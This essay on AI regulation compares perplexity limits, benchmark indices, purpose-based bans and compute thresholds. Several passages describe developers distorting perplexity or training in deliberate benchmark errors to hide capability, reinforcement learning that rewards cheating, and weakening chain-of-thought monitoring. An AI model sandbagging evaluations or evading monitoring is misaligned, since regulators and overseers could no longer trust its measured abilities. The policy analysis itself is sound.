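In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores on 22 November and argued for perplexity as a common measure for all developers. He proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after meeting a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

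Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each threshold. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) concludes in *People must remain in control of the future* that the plan amounts to no limits at all. That is harsh on an opening proposal, but a legislature would have to write nearly all the operative clauses itself. Pachocki had been more definite about enforcement in September, when *An Alien Mind* (2026) called for mandatory safety bars and suggested that outside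 auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

The best argument for perplexity as a legal limit is that developers can predict it, which gives them more notice than most status rules do. Loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as training compute grows, so engineers can extrapolate from small models. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that runs of 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP end with losses of 0.90, 0.82 and 0.756. The amount by which loss exceeds 0.50 shrinks by a fifth each time, so a run of 10^24 FLOP should end near 0.705. If the law bans models below 0.70, the developer knows before starting that the run will probably be lawful, but only just. It can also measure the loss throughout the run and stop before crossing the limit.

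Perplexity also reflects better methods, which a compute cap misses. Developer B used less computation than Developer A but got more out of it, so it would probably have had the lower loss, and a perplexity limit could have covered the right company. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute.

Choosing the number would still involve guesswork. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The pace at which loss falls is also unstable. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at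 the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text to test on.

### Abilities that perplexity misses

On 4 December Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining why loss alone would make a poor limit. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, because each company tests on its own data.

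The main objection is that perplexity measures the model after pre-training but before reinforcement learning, which now produces much of a model's ability. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal index of general ability. The figures below come from *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the reply.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
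|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the stronger model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

Perplexity has tracked models' abilities better at some times than at others. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws aimed at the scale of pre-training were becoming less effective, because pre-training might be reaching its limits and companies were turning to reasoning instead. OpenAI's figures support this for the period up to GPT-5.2, whose loss was close to that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Pre-training then improved sharply in 2026. A regulator using a perplexity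 limit would have seen little progress for most of three years and a great deal in the fourth, though models improved throughout.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying this may be "a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can reward a model for cheating. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

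*An Alien Mind* helps to make the case for a perplexity limit. OpenAI monitors its models largely by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. Pachocki reports that better pre-training makes models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning, which is one of several reasons this monitoring is becoming less reliable. Written reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, so the score is a rough measure of what a model can do without leaving a record for its monitors to read. Perplexity is therefore a better fit than the table suggests if the main danger is unmonitored ability, but limiting it could make things worse if the main danger is badly rewarded training. The two companies' evidence doesn't settle which danger is greater.

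Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, narrowly favor the proposal. They think existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. In their view, this makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit kept them from using. If the limit were lifted or a company broke it, AI ability could jump. They would prefer a proposal that also restricted work on training methods.

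A conduct rule could cover reinforcement learning without relying on a measured score. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest limiting the compute that companies use to improve AI by any method, and they deliberately define the category too broadly rather than too narrowly. Anthropic has adopted a simpler conduct rule for itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

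### Raising perplexity on purpose

Companies normally want their models to have low perplexity, but under a legal limit based on that score, a company with a strong model would want a high one. Kaplan thinks the company could raise its score with almost no downside.

In a crude example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because the formula takes the logarithm of zero. Any auditor would notice that. A subtler method is to take a small share of the probability from the model's predictions and spread it evenly over the whole vocabulary. Every token keeps its rank, so a program that always picks the most likely token still writes the same text. Yet moving 6 percent of the probability this way raises a loss of 0.70 to about 0.76. On OpenAI's scale, that would hide the whole advance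 from the first mathematical breakthroughs to the next group of abilities the company expects.

An auditor could find this trick by reading the code. If the developer had instead trained the distortion into the weights, the auditor might need to train the model further to recover its real performance. Larsen and colleagues think that auditors could detect most flagrant cheating, but that some cases would be unclear even in principle. For example, a company might train its models to predict several tokens at once, for good engineering reasons, and make them worse at predicting one. A statute could make it an offence to raise a model's perplexity in order to evade the limit, but that would be a conduct rule, and the prosecutor would have to prove the company's purpose.

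Checking the score also requires access that few outsiders have. The auditor must run the pre-trained model, which customers never see, and must be sure that the company handed over the right one. Larsen and colleagues expect a third party could easily build a shared test set. Its text would have to stay secret, since a company could train on it, but then developers couldn't measure their own compliance exactly. A regulator could publish similar text for practice and leave a margin for the difference between the two texts.

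### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The alternative is to score the finished model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark soon stops being useful. Understanding AI cites MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 percent without cheating, and a law banning models that score above 95 percent would ban nothing.

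The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many benchmarks. It uses the method that Ho and colleagues developed with 38 of them. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model two units above it 88 percent. Software then finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the real scores at once. Two models can therefore share a scale even if they haven't taken the same tests, and new, harder benchmarks can replace the old ones.

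The index includes gains from reinforcement learning. On the original scale, o3 scores 2.51 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, while ranking them by loss reverses the order. Ho and colleagues also found that the index predicts fairly well the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time people need to do them. By their formula, o3 should manage tasks e^(3.69 × 0.42) ≈ 4.7 times as long as GPT-4.5 can.

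The score is awkward as a legal trigger because its units are arbitrary. Doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope would fit the data equally well, so someone has to fix the scale. The public version does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores also change when the data change. In one table from Epoch AI, o3 scores 146.76, and in another it scores 147.06. Under a ban on models above 147, o3 would be legal by the first table and illegal by the second, even though the model was the same. A statute could freeze one set of benchmarks, but leading models would eventually score near the maximum on them, as they have on MMLU, and the set would no longer distinguish between those models.

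The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.2 at 152.03, with a range from 148.95 to 156.95. If the limit were 150, the best estimate would be above it but the bottom of the range would be below it, so a prosecutor who had to prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt would probably lose. A court also could not simply use a company's own figures. Anthropic's index adapts Epoch's but relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and according to the notes titled *Epoch AI*, the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

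A developer could easily lower its model's score on purpose by training it to answer a small share of questions wrongly. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a fall from 80 to 70 percent lowers the implied ability by 0.54 units. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, so a developer could conceal about a year of progress if its model failed one in eight of the questions it could have answered on every such benchmark. The developer could also hand over the model with poor tools and prompts. Tools and prompts affect scores enough that Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for lightly and heavily optimised set-ups.

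A single score also doesn't show how a system's ability varies from skill to skill. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one figure cannot fully capture ability, and found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one involving images, than their overall scores predicted. A system can therefore have one dangerous skill despite a low score on the index or in a comparison with people across 100 tasks. Measuring perplexity on program code would be no better at detecting that skill.

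### Which number to put in a law

| | Training compute | Perplexity | Benchmark index |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer knows it | Before training | Roughly before training, exactly during it | After post-training, for one set-up at a time |
| Who can check it | Inspectors with access to chips and records | Auditors who can run the pre-trained model on a secret text | Anyone who can use the product |
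| How to evade the limit | Distillation, split runs, more efficient methods | Distorted probabilities, more reinforcement learning | Deliberate errors, weak tools and prompts |
| How closely it follows danger | Loosely, and less each year | Better for pre-training, but leaves out everything later | Best for general ability, but can miss a single dangerous skill |

Training compute is still the easiest of these measures to defend as the basis for a criminal ban. If a company can change a model's score without changing what the model can do, a status rule based on that score is less certain than a compute cap, even if the score is precise.

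Perplexity would be more useful as a second trigger in an approval scheme. Suppose a developer needs permission for any run that exceeds 10^24 FLOP or has a forecast loss below 0.70. A company with unusually efficient methods could no longer avoid review by using less compute, and a mistaken forecast would lead to a delay instead of a prosecution. The company might still forecast a higher loss than it expects, but auditors could compare the forecast with the final loss.

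That leaves post-training, when regulators could treat a high index score as grounds for inspection without treating a low one as proof of safety. Kaplan proposes tracking general ability after training, along with how well a model can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are narrower and more directly related to the danger than perplexity or the index, but a legislature would find them much harder to reduce to a number.

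## Bans on tools made for a purpose

Many laws identify a tool by what somebody made it for, whereas compute caps, capability bans and perplexity limits depend on something an engineer can count or test. Britain's Prevention of Crime Act 1953 restricts carrying articles "made or adapted for use for causing injury" in public. A flick knife always meets that description. A kitchen knife cuts just as well but is not made to injure, so under that Act the prosecutor has to prove that the person carrying it meant to hurt somebody.

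A ban on tools made for a purpose is a hybrid of a ban on conduct and a ban on a kind of system. It depends on the maker's aim, so the law may treat two identical programs differently. If one company markets a program for touching up family photos and another markets the same code for undressing strangers in photos, the ban may cover only the second company.

### What Article 5 forbids

Most items in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act describe a type of AI system and forbid anyone to place it on the EU market, put it into service or use it. The article's title, "Prohibited AI practices", suggests a list of acts instead.

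| What the item concerns | Forbidden acts | What decides whether it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities | Marketing, putting into service, using | The aim or effect, and the likelihood of serious harm |
| Social scoring | Same | The purpose, and the unfair treatment that follows |
| Predicting crime from profiling alone; inferring emotions at work or school; deducing race, beliefs or sexuality from biometric data | Same | The purpose |
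| Building face databases by untargeted scraping | Same | How the system gathers the images |
| Live facial recognition for policing in public places | Using only | Who uses it, where and why |
| Intimate images without consent; child sexual abuse material | Marketing, putting into service, using | The purpose, or foreseeable output without safeguards |

The scraping ban is the clearest conduct rule. It covers a company that fills a face database with every photo its software can find online, but not one that builds an equally good database from paid volunteers. The ban applies to systems that scrape rather than to scraping itself, but it singles out those systems only because of how they gather photos. The policing ban is also about conduct, since it doesn't forbid making or selling the cameras and software.

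The ban on emotion recognition depends on purpose. Article 5 prohibits a shop from using software to read moods from the faces of its staff, but not from those of its customers.

As Hernandez points out, no item stops a company from building these systems internally. That would be a serious gap in a law against superintelligence. The manipulation item covers harm that is only reasonably likely, and the emotion item requires no proof of harm, so Hernandez goes too far in objecting that the bans take effect only once a deployed system's harm has become measurable.

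### GPT-4o and emotion inference

Rules like these are hard to apply to a general-purpose model because it has no single purpose. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, gives an example in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. When OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o in May 2024, a researcher turned on a phone camera and asked the model to guess his emotional state, which it did. Ball asked whether ChatGPT was now unlawful in European schools and workplaces.

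The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, approved in February 2025, distinguish putting a system into service from using it. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary, "putting into service" means supplying a system for first use for its intended purpose, judged partly by the information the provider supplies. "Use" is much broader and includes even misuse that nobody could have foreseen. So OpenAI does not put ChatGPT into service for reading workers' emotions just by supplying a general assistant, but an employer who has ChatGPT read staff emotions is covered by "use".

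Under the guidelines, providers should also build in feasible safeguards against foreseeable prohibited uses and rule out those uses in their terms. The guidelines limit the ban on inferring emotions to biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Article 5 therefore stops an employer from using GPT-4o to look for frustration in workers' facial expressions, but not in their emails.

The wording of the emotion item leaves some doubt about providers. The phrase "for this specific purpose" follows "putting into service" but not "placing on the market", so a strict reader could argue that marketing a general model that can infer emotions breaches the ban. The better reading is probably that "AI systems to infer emotions" already means systems intended for that purpose, because otherwise the item would ban nearly every model that can process images.

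Ball objects to the whole approach because anyone may lawfully read a colleague's face. This objection overlooks scale, since software could keep a minute-by-minute record of five hundred employees, which a manager glancing at a colleague does not do. Ball would prefer to apply ordinary law to whatever people do with AI, so that fraud, for example, is treated as fraud whatever tool is used. The "conduct" Ball would regulate is the user's, not the developer's.

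### Laws against nudification tools

Nudification tools turn a photo of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two items to Article 5, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. A provider may not market or put into service a system if either of these is true:

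- Making such material is its intended purpose.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Using a system is unlawful only if the user's purpose is to make the material. A magazine can therefore use a badly protected image generator for its cover art.

The test of intended purpose is an ordinary purpose rule, but the test of foreseeable output is closer to a status rule because it depends on what the system does and how well it is protected, regardless of what its maker wanted. The second test is also the one that matters for general models, such as X's Grok. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland have opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images, including those from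 Grok.

Neither test makes an ability unlawful in itself. The regulation's preamble states that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. A company may therefore train a model that could produce the forbidden material, and breaks the law only if it releases the model without adequate protection. Under a capability ban like the one in S. 5493, the model itself would be unlawful.

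National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the bans, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Fines can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so some terms are still unsettled. For example, "reproducible" plainly excludes a single accident, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that produces a forbidden image once in 500 attempts.

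Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates two criminal offences. The first is building or modifying anything for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or in making them easier to create. The second is possessing or supplying a thing "made or adapted for use" in that way. The maximum sentence is five years. The official text still lists the section as not in force.

Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a generator of fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. Merely keeping a nudification program on a laptop is not an offence under this section. Section 72, by contrast, will criminalise possession of the tools it covers once it takes effect.

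The EU's institutions also provisionally agreed in June 2026 to update their criminal law on child sexual abuse, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting abuse material. The new rules address AI systems "specifically designed or adapted" to produce such material, but still need formal adoption and then national legislation.

American law has concentrated on the images. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not ban the tools used to make them. Some states have targeted suppliers. Under California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, victims and public prosecutors can sue people who knowingly help a service whose *primary purpose* is making sexual deepfakes. A Minnesota bill introduced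 in 2025 proposed civil penalties of up to $500,000 each time a service let someone in the state use it to nudify an image.

### Proving what a tool is for

A developer accused under any of these laws will rarely admit to the forbidden purpose. Under section 99, the test is what a reasonable person, "having regard to all the circumstances", would consider the thing to be for. Suppose a company calls its app a virtual fitting room, but trained it on 20,000 pairs of clothed and naked photos, advertises that users can "see what's underneath", and sells a paid version that removes the clothing from photos. A jury would easily conclude from this evidence that the app is for creating nude images, regardless of its terms of service.

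Most evidence of a tool's purpose comes from the company's records and marketing rather than the model. Testing helps, because an app that can only undress people is unlikely to have another purpose, but it is less informative for more general tools. Enforcing a purpose ban therefore depends more on investigators who can get hold of training data, internal messages and advertisements than on the good evaluators required for a capability ban.

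Section 72 contains no reasonable-person test. English courts may borrow from the law on weapons, which uses nearly the same words. In *R v Simpson* (1983), the Court of Appeal held that a flick knife is by its nature made for causing injury, even though some people use one innocently. The court considered the type of article rather than a particular manufacturer's intention. That approach would work for a well-known abuse-image generator, but less well for a new file that nobody has classified.

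Another offence in the British Act depends on the user's purpose instead. According to Kingsley Napley, a London law firm, it covers installing or adapting equipment with the intention of using it for covert intimate recordings. An ordinary camera can therefore qualify. Under section 72, by contrast, the prosecutor of someone who possesses a generator has to show what it was made or adapted for, possibly by a stranger in another country, but need not prove that the accused planned to use it.

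Two defences make the offence less harsh. The accused must prove either that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the thing was, or that someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Under section 99, a developer's main defence is to prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent, so its liability depends on its safeguards as well as its aim.

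### A lawful model with a small add-on

Hardly anyone who wants a nudification tool trains one from scratch. It is much cheaper to adapt a general image model whose weights are already public, often with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one layer of the model stores its weights as a square table, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin tables, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096). Their product has the same shape as W, so software can simply add it:

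new weights = W + BA

The two thin tables hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent of the original. A hobbyist can train them on a single good graphics card and share them as a small file. The file is useless without the general model, but anyone who has that model can load it in moments.

British law clearly covers the add-on. Both sections define a "thing" to include "information in electronic form", and both cover things that merely *facilitate* making the images, so a LoRA trained on abuse images qualifies even though it cannot produce a picture by itself. The general model stays lawful because nobody made it for that purpose. If someone merges the two into one file, that copy has been adapted and falls under the ban, but unmodified copies of the general model do not.

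European law is less clear because Article 5 forbids AI *systems*. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary from a Swedish digital-rights group, Alexandersson (2026) writes that someone who makes a LoRA for undressing people counts as the provider of a prohibited system, and that sharing it in the EU is illegal, but also that the ban does not obviously cover distributing model weights themselves. The doubt is reasonable, since neither weights nor an add-on such as a LoRA can generate anything without software to run them. A court that looked to the ban's purpose would probably treat a ready-to-load add-on as part of a system, but a company facing a €35 million fine could reasonably argue that the add-on is only a component.

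The developer of the general model is responsible for foreseeable output that requires no "significant technical modification". Training a new LoRA might well count as significant, but loading a published one takes a few clicks, and developers of image models know that such files exist. If loading one does not count as significant, the developer has to guard against it, which it cannot do reliably once the weights are public. The regulation's preamble softens this duty by tying the assessment of corrective measures to how the provider releases the system. It explicitly mentions open-source releases but does not specify how much protection they need.

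Many open tools would fail even a lenient test. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's study of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Seven of nine top image tools would undress a woman when given a plain prompt, with no add-on or special skill needed. Only 3 percent of tools had any moderation.

### Video recorders and DVD locks

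American copyright law has dealt for decades with tools that have both lawful and infringing uses. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios tried to hold Sony responsible for copying by owners of its Betamax video recorder. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four, holding that selling a copying machine does not make the seller liable for buyers' infringement if the machine is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Most owners recorded programmes to watch later, which the Court considered fair use.

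The *Sony* test protects nearly every general-purpose model, however dangerous. Developer B's model, which scored 80 on the invented test of breaking into networks, can also find weaknesses that a bank needs to fix. That is a substantial lawful use, and the *Sony* test does not weigh it against the harm the model could do.

The Court later limited the protection in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). It held that a company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable, even if the product has lawful uses. The evidence against the file-sharing companies included their efforts to attract former users of Napster, a service notorious for piracy, and their failure to develop filters. The Court added that a missing filter would not be enough without other evidence of intent. Under the EU's test of foreseeable output, by contrast, inadequate safeguards can make it unlawful to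 market a system even if its maker had no bad intent.

Congress took a stricter approach to digital locks in 1998, in section 1201 of the copyright statute. For locks that control *access* to a work, such as the encryption on a DVD, the section forbids both breaking the lock and supplying tools to break it. For locks that only prevent *copying*, it forbids the tools but not the act, partly because copying can be fair use. A tool falls under the ban if it meets any one of three conditions:

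- Somebody primarily designed or produced it to get around the lock.
- It has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from that.
- Somebody markets it for that.

The ban covers any "component, or part thereof", so a supplier cannot avoid it by selling the forbidden part separately. Similar words in Article 5 would settle most of the doubt about add-ons.

Courts have also had to decide whether a tool's purpose means its maker's motive or its function. In *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2000), the defendants had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, and argued that its developers wrote it to let people play DVDs on Linux computers. The judge held that this motive did not matter, since the program's function was to defeat the encryption. By the same reasoning, a developer who designs a tool to digitally undress people in pictures cannot escape a ban on such tools by saying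 that the pictures are satire.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain users from Section 1201's ban on breaking access locks, but the exemptions do not extend to its ban on supplying tools. Somebody may therefore have permission to break a lock but no one who can lawfully supply the tools. A ban on hacking tools could leave security researchers in the same position unless it exempted their suppliers too.

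The table compares how the tests would probably treat four image tools. It applies the reasoning of the two copyright rules to a subject they do not cover.

| Tool | *Sony* and *Grokster* | Section 1201 | UK section 99 | EU Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App advertised for undressing strangers | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| General model without safeguards | Lawful | Lawful | Probably lawful | Unlawful if the output is foreseeable and reproducible |
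| General model with strong safeguards | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Add-on trained to undress people | Depends on lawful uses and promotion | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unclear on its own |

### Regulating use, and the problem of copies

The rules differ mainly on general models without safeguards. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that lawmakers should mostly leave such models alone and regulate uses and their effects. Software built for one kind of decision, such as screening job applicants or tenants, raises similar worries about fairness wherever people use it, so common rules make sense. A general model may screen applicants, but it may also write children's stories or computer code. The risks of these uses have little in common, so a rule about the model has to leave out most of what makes each use risky.

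Wang and colleagues argue that all of a model's uses share its technical properties, such as its size and training compute. Regulators like these properties because they are easy to define and measure, but they are often poor proxies for harm. The resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang and colleagues would use technical proxies sparingly and look at the whole chain of people and institutions through which a particular use causes harm.

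This is a strong argument against using a compute threshold to prevent discrimination or fake nudes. It is weaker against the EU's new bans, which apply to general models but set no compute or size threshold. Each ban specifies a forbidden output and requires safeguards against it. This works because everyone can recognise the forbidden output, but lawmakers would need a separate rule for each new harm.

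Regulating use can also be more intrusive than it sounds. Ball's essay quotes Mowshowitz, who argues that controlling use means checking what everybody does with AI and ends in universal surveillance, while a laboratory can handle a rule about the technology by itself. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, whose views Ball was criticising, agreed in the comments that Ball's approach would be better than the EU's. But he thought it was still broader than using a compute threshold to select a few laboratories for oversight, and irrelevant to deciding which ones to oversee.

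Copying is the most serious difficulty for rules about use. If a published tool spreads to a million computers and one user in a thousand misuses it, there are a thousand separate offenders, most of them working in private. Alexandersson notes that authorities cannot block a model that runs offline and will not search everyone's hard disk, so they will usually learn of an offence only when the resulting images spread, a victim complains or another investigation finds them.

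Alexandersson also reads Article 5 as covering a private person who makes such images at home. That is doubtful, because the AI Act regulates use by "deployers", and its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. National criminal law would have to deal with most individual users, so the EU has good reason to concentrate on suppliers. The Commission has already asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to stop nudification apps from spreading through their services.

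Bans on tools, too, are hard to enforce when the tools can be copied. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. The ban was only a day old, so this doesn't prove much. Still, closing ten sites is easier than finding a thousand users, and it makes the tool harder to get for people who would not install a model themselves.

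How much enforcement helps depends on how many misuses a society can tolerate. If it stops 90 percent of a thousand offenders, a hundred remain. For fake nudes, that would be a large improvement, and the remaining victims could still seek a remedy. If the tool could help design a pandemic virus, even one remaining offender could be too many, and punishment afterwards would not undo the harm. For harms of that size, the law has to act before anyone publishes the tool.

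A purpose test alone cannot reliably identify the most dangerous systems, because their developers may have excellent intentions. A company building superintelligence would probably say, perhaps sincerely, that its purpose was to cure disease. A purpose test works better for products with few respectable uses, and for substances such as toxic chemicals, whose users can be required to show a permitted purpose. The EU's test of foreseeable output is more promising for general AI because it doesn't depend on the developer's motives. For a model that could be used for break-ins, the result would depend on whether break-ins are a foreseeable and reproducible output, and whether the safeguards reliably prevent them. The developer could try to meet that standard while it kept the weights on its own servers, but if it published them, users could remove the safeguards.

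## Statutes that define models by their training and developers by their size

The EU's test of foreseeable output applies to general models of any size. The AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to the most advanced models, which it identifies mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models also start from the number of operations used in training. All three laws therefore use hybrid definitions.

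None of these laws bans a model. In the EU, a company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft (European Commission, *General FAQ*). These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). Article 93 of the AI Act comes closest to a ban, since it lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a particular model.

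California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or an updated version of an existing one, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. Developers that meet these requirements may train models of any size.

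New York's RAISE Act originally came closer to a ban. The legislature's June 2025 bill would have forbidden large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments dropped the prohibition. The amended act largely follows SB 53, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and focus on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

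### A presumption in Europe, a fixed line in California

The AI Act's underlying test is capability. Under *Article 51* (European Commission), a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Taken alone, that would be a vague status rule. The Act makes it workable by presuming that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. That figure was still in the text as of July 2026.

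Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the company should notify the Commission within two weeks. If the estimate is lower, the company should keep counting throughout the model's life, because later training may raise the total above that threshold.

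The company can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. It may use test results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished, along with details of the model's design and data. The company bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model still poses the risk even when well guarded. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it tells the company.

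The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the Act's criteria, starting with the number of parameters, the data and the training compute, followed by test results and the number of users. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. A designated provider's duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision, so it is not retrospectively liable if its model turns out to be more capable than it expected.

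SB 53 has no such flexibility. It defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the law covers anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, so it can apply to a developer before the training run passes 10^26 operations.

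Suppose Developers A and B scale up their training runs, first tenfold and then a hundredfold. A's models remain weak for their size, while B's match the best in the world.

| Model | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, weak | Presumed to have systemic risk, but A can rebut this | Not a frontier model |
| B, 9 × 10^24 FLOP, strong | No presumption, but the Commission can designate it | Not a frontier model |
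| A, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, weak | Presumed, but A can rebut this | Frontier model |
| B, 9 × 10^25 FLOP, strong | Presumed, and a rebuttal would probably fail | Not a frontier model |

European law allows a classification based on compute to be corrected in both directions, while California's law applies its compute threshold even when that misclassifies a model. In Schauer's terms, California has entrenched its rule and the EU has only partly done so. The EU's approach classifies models more accurately, but A must prepare a case and B must wait to see whether the Commission acts.

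The EU takes the same approach to deciding which models are general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP of training compute for models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is still not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the threshold may qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks well. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but prefers it because companies can estimate it fairly easily.

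### When a modified model becomes a new one

Thousands of companies adapt models that others trained. If every adaptation counted as a new model, a bank that fine-tuned a chatbot would take on the duties of the chatbot's original developer. The Commission therefore treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

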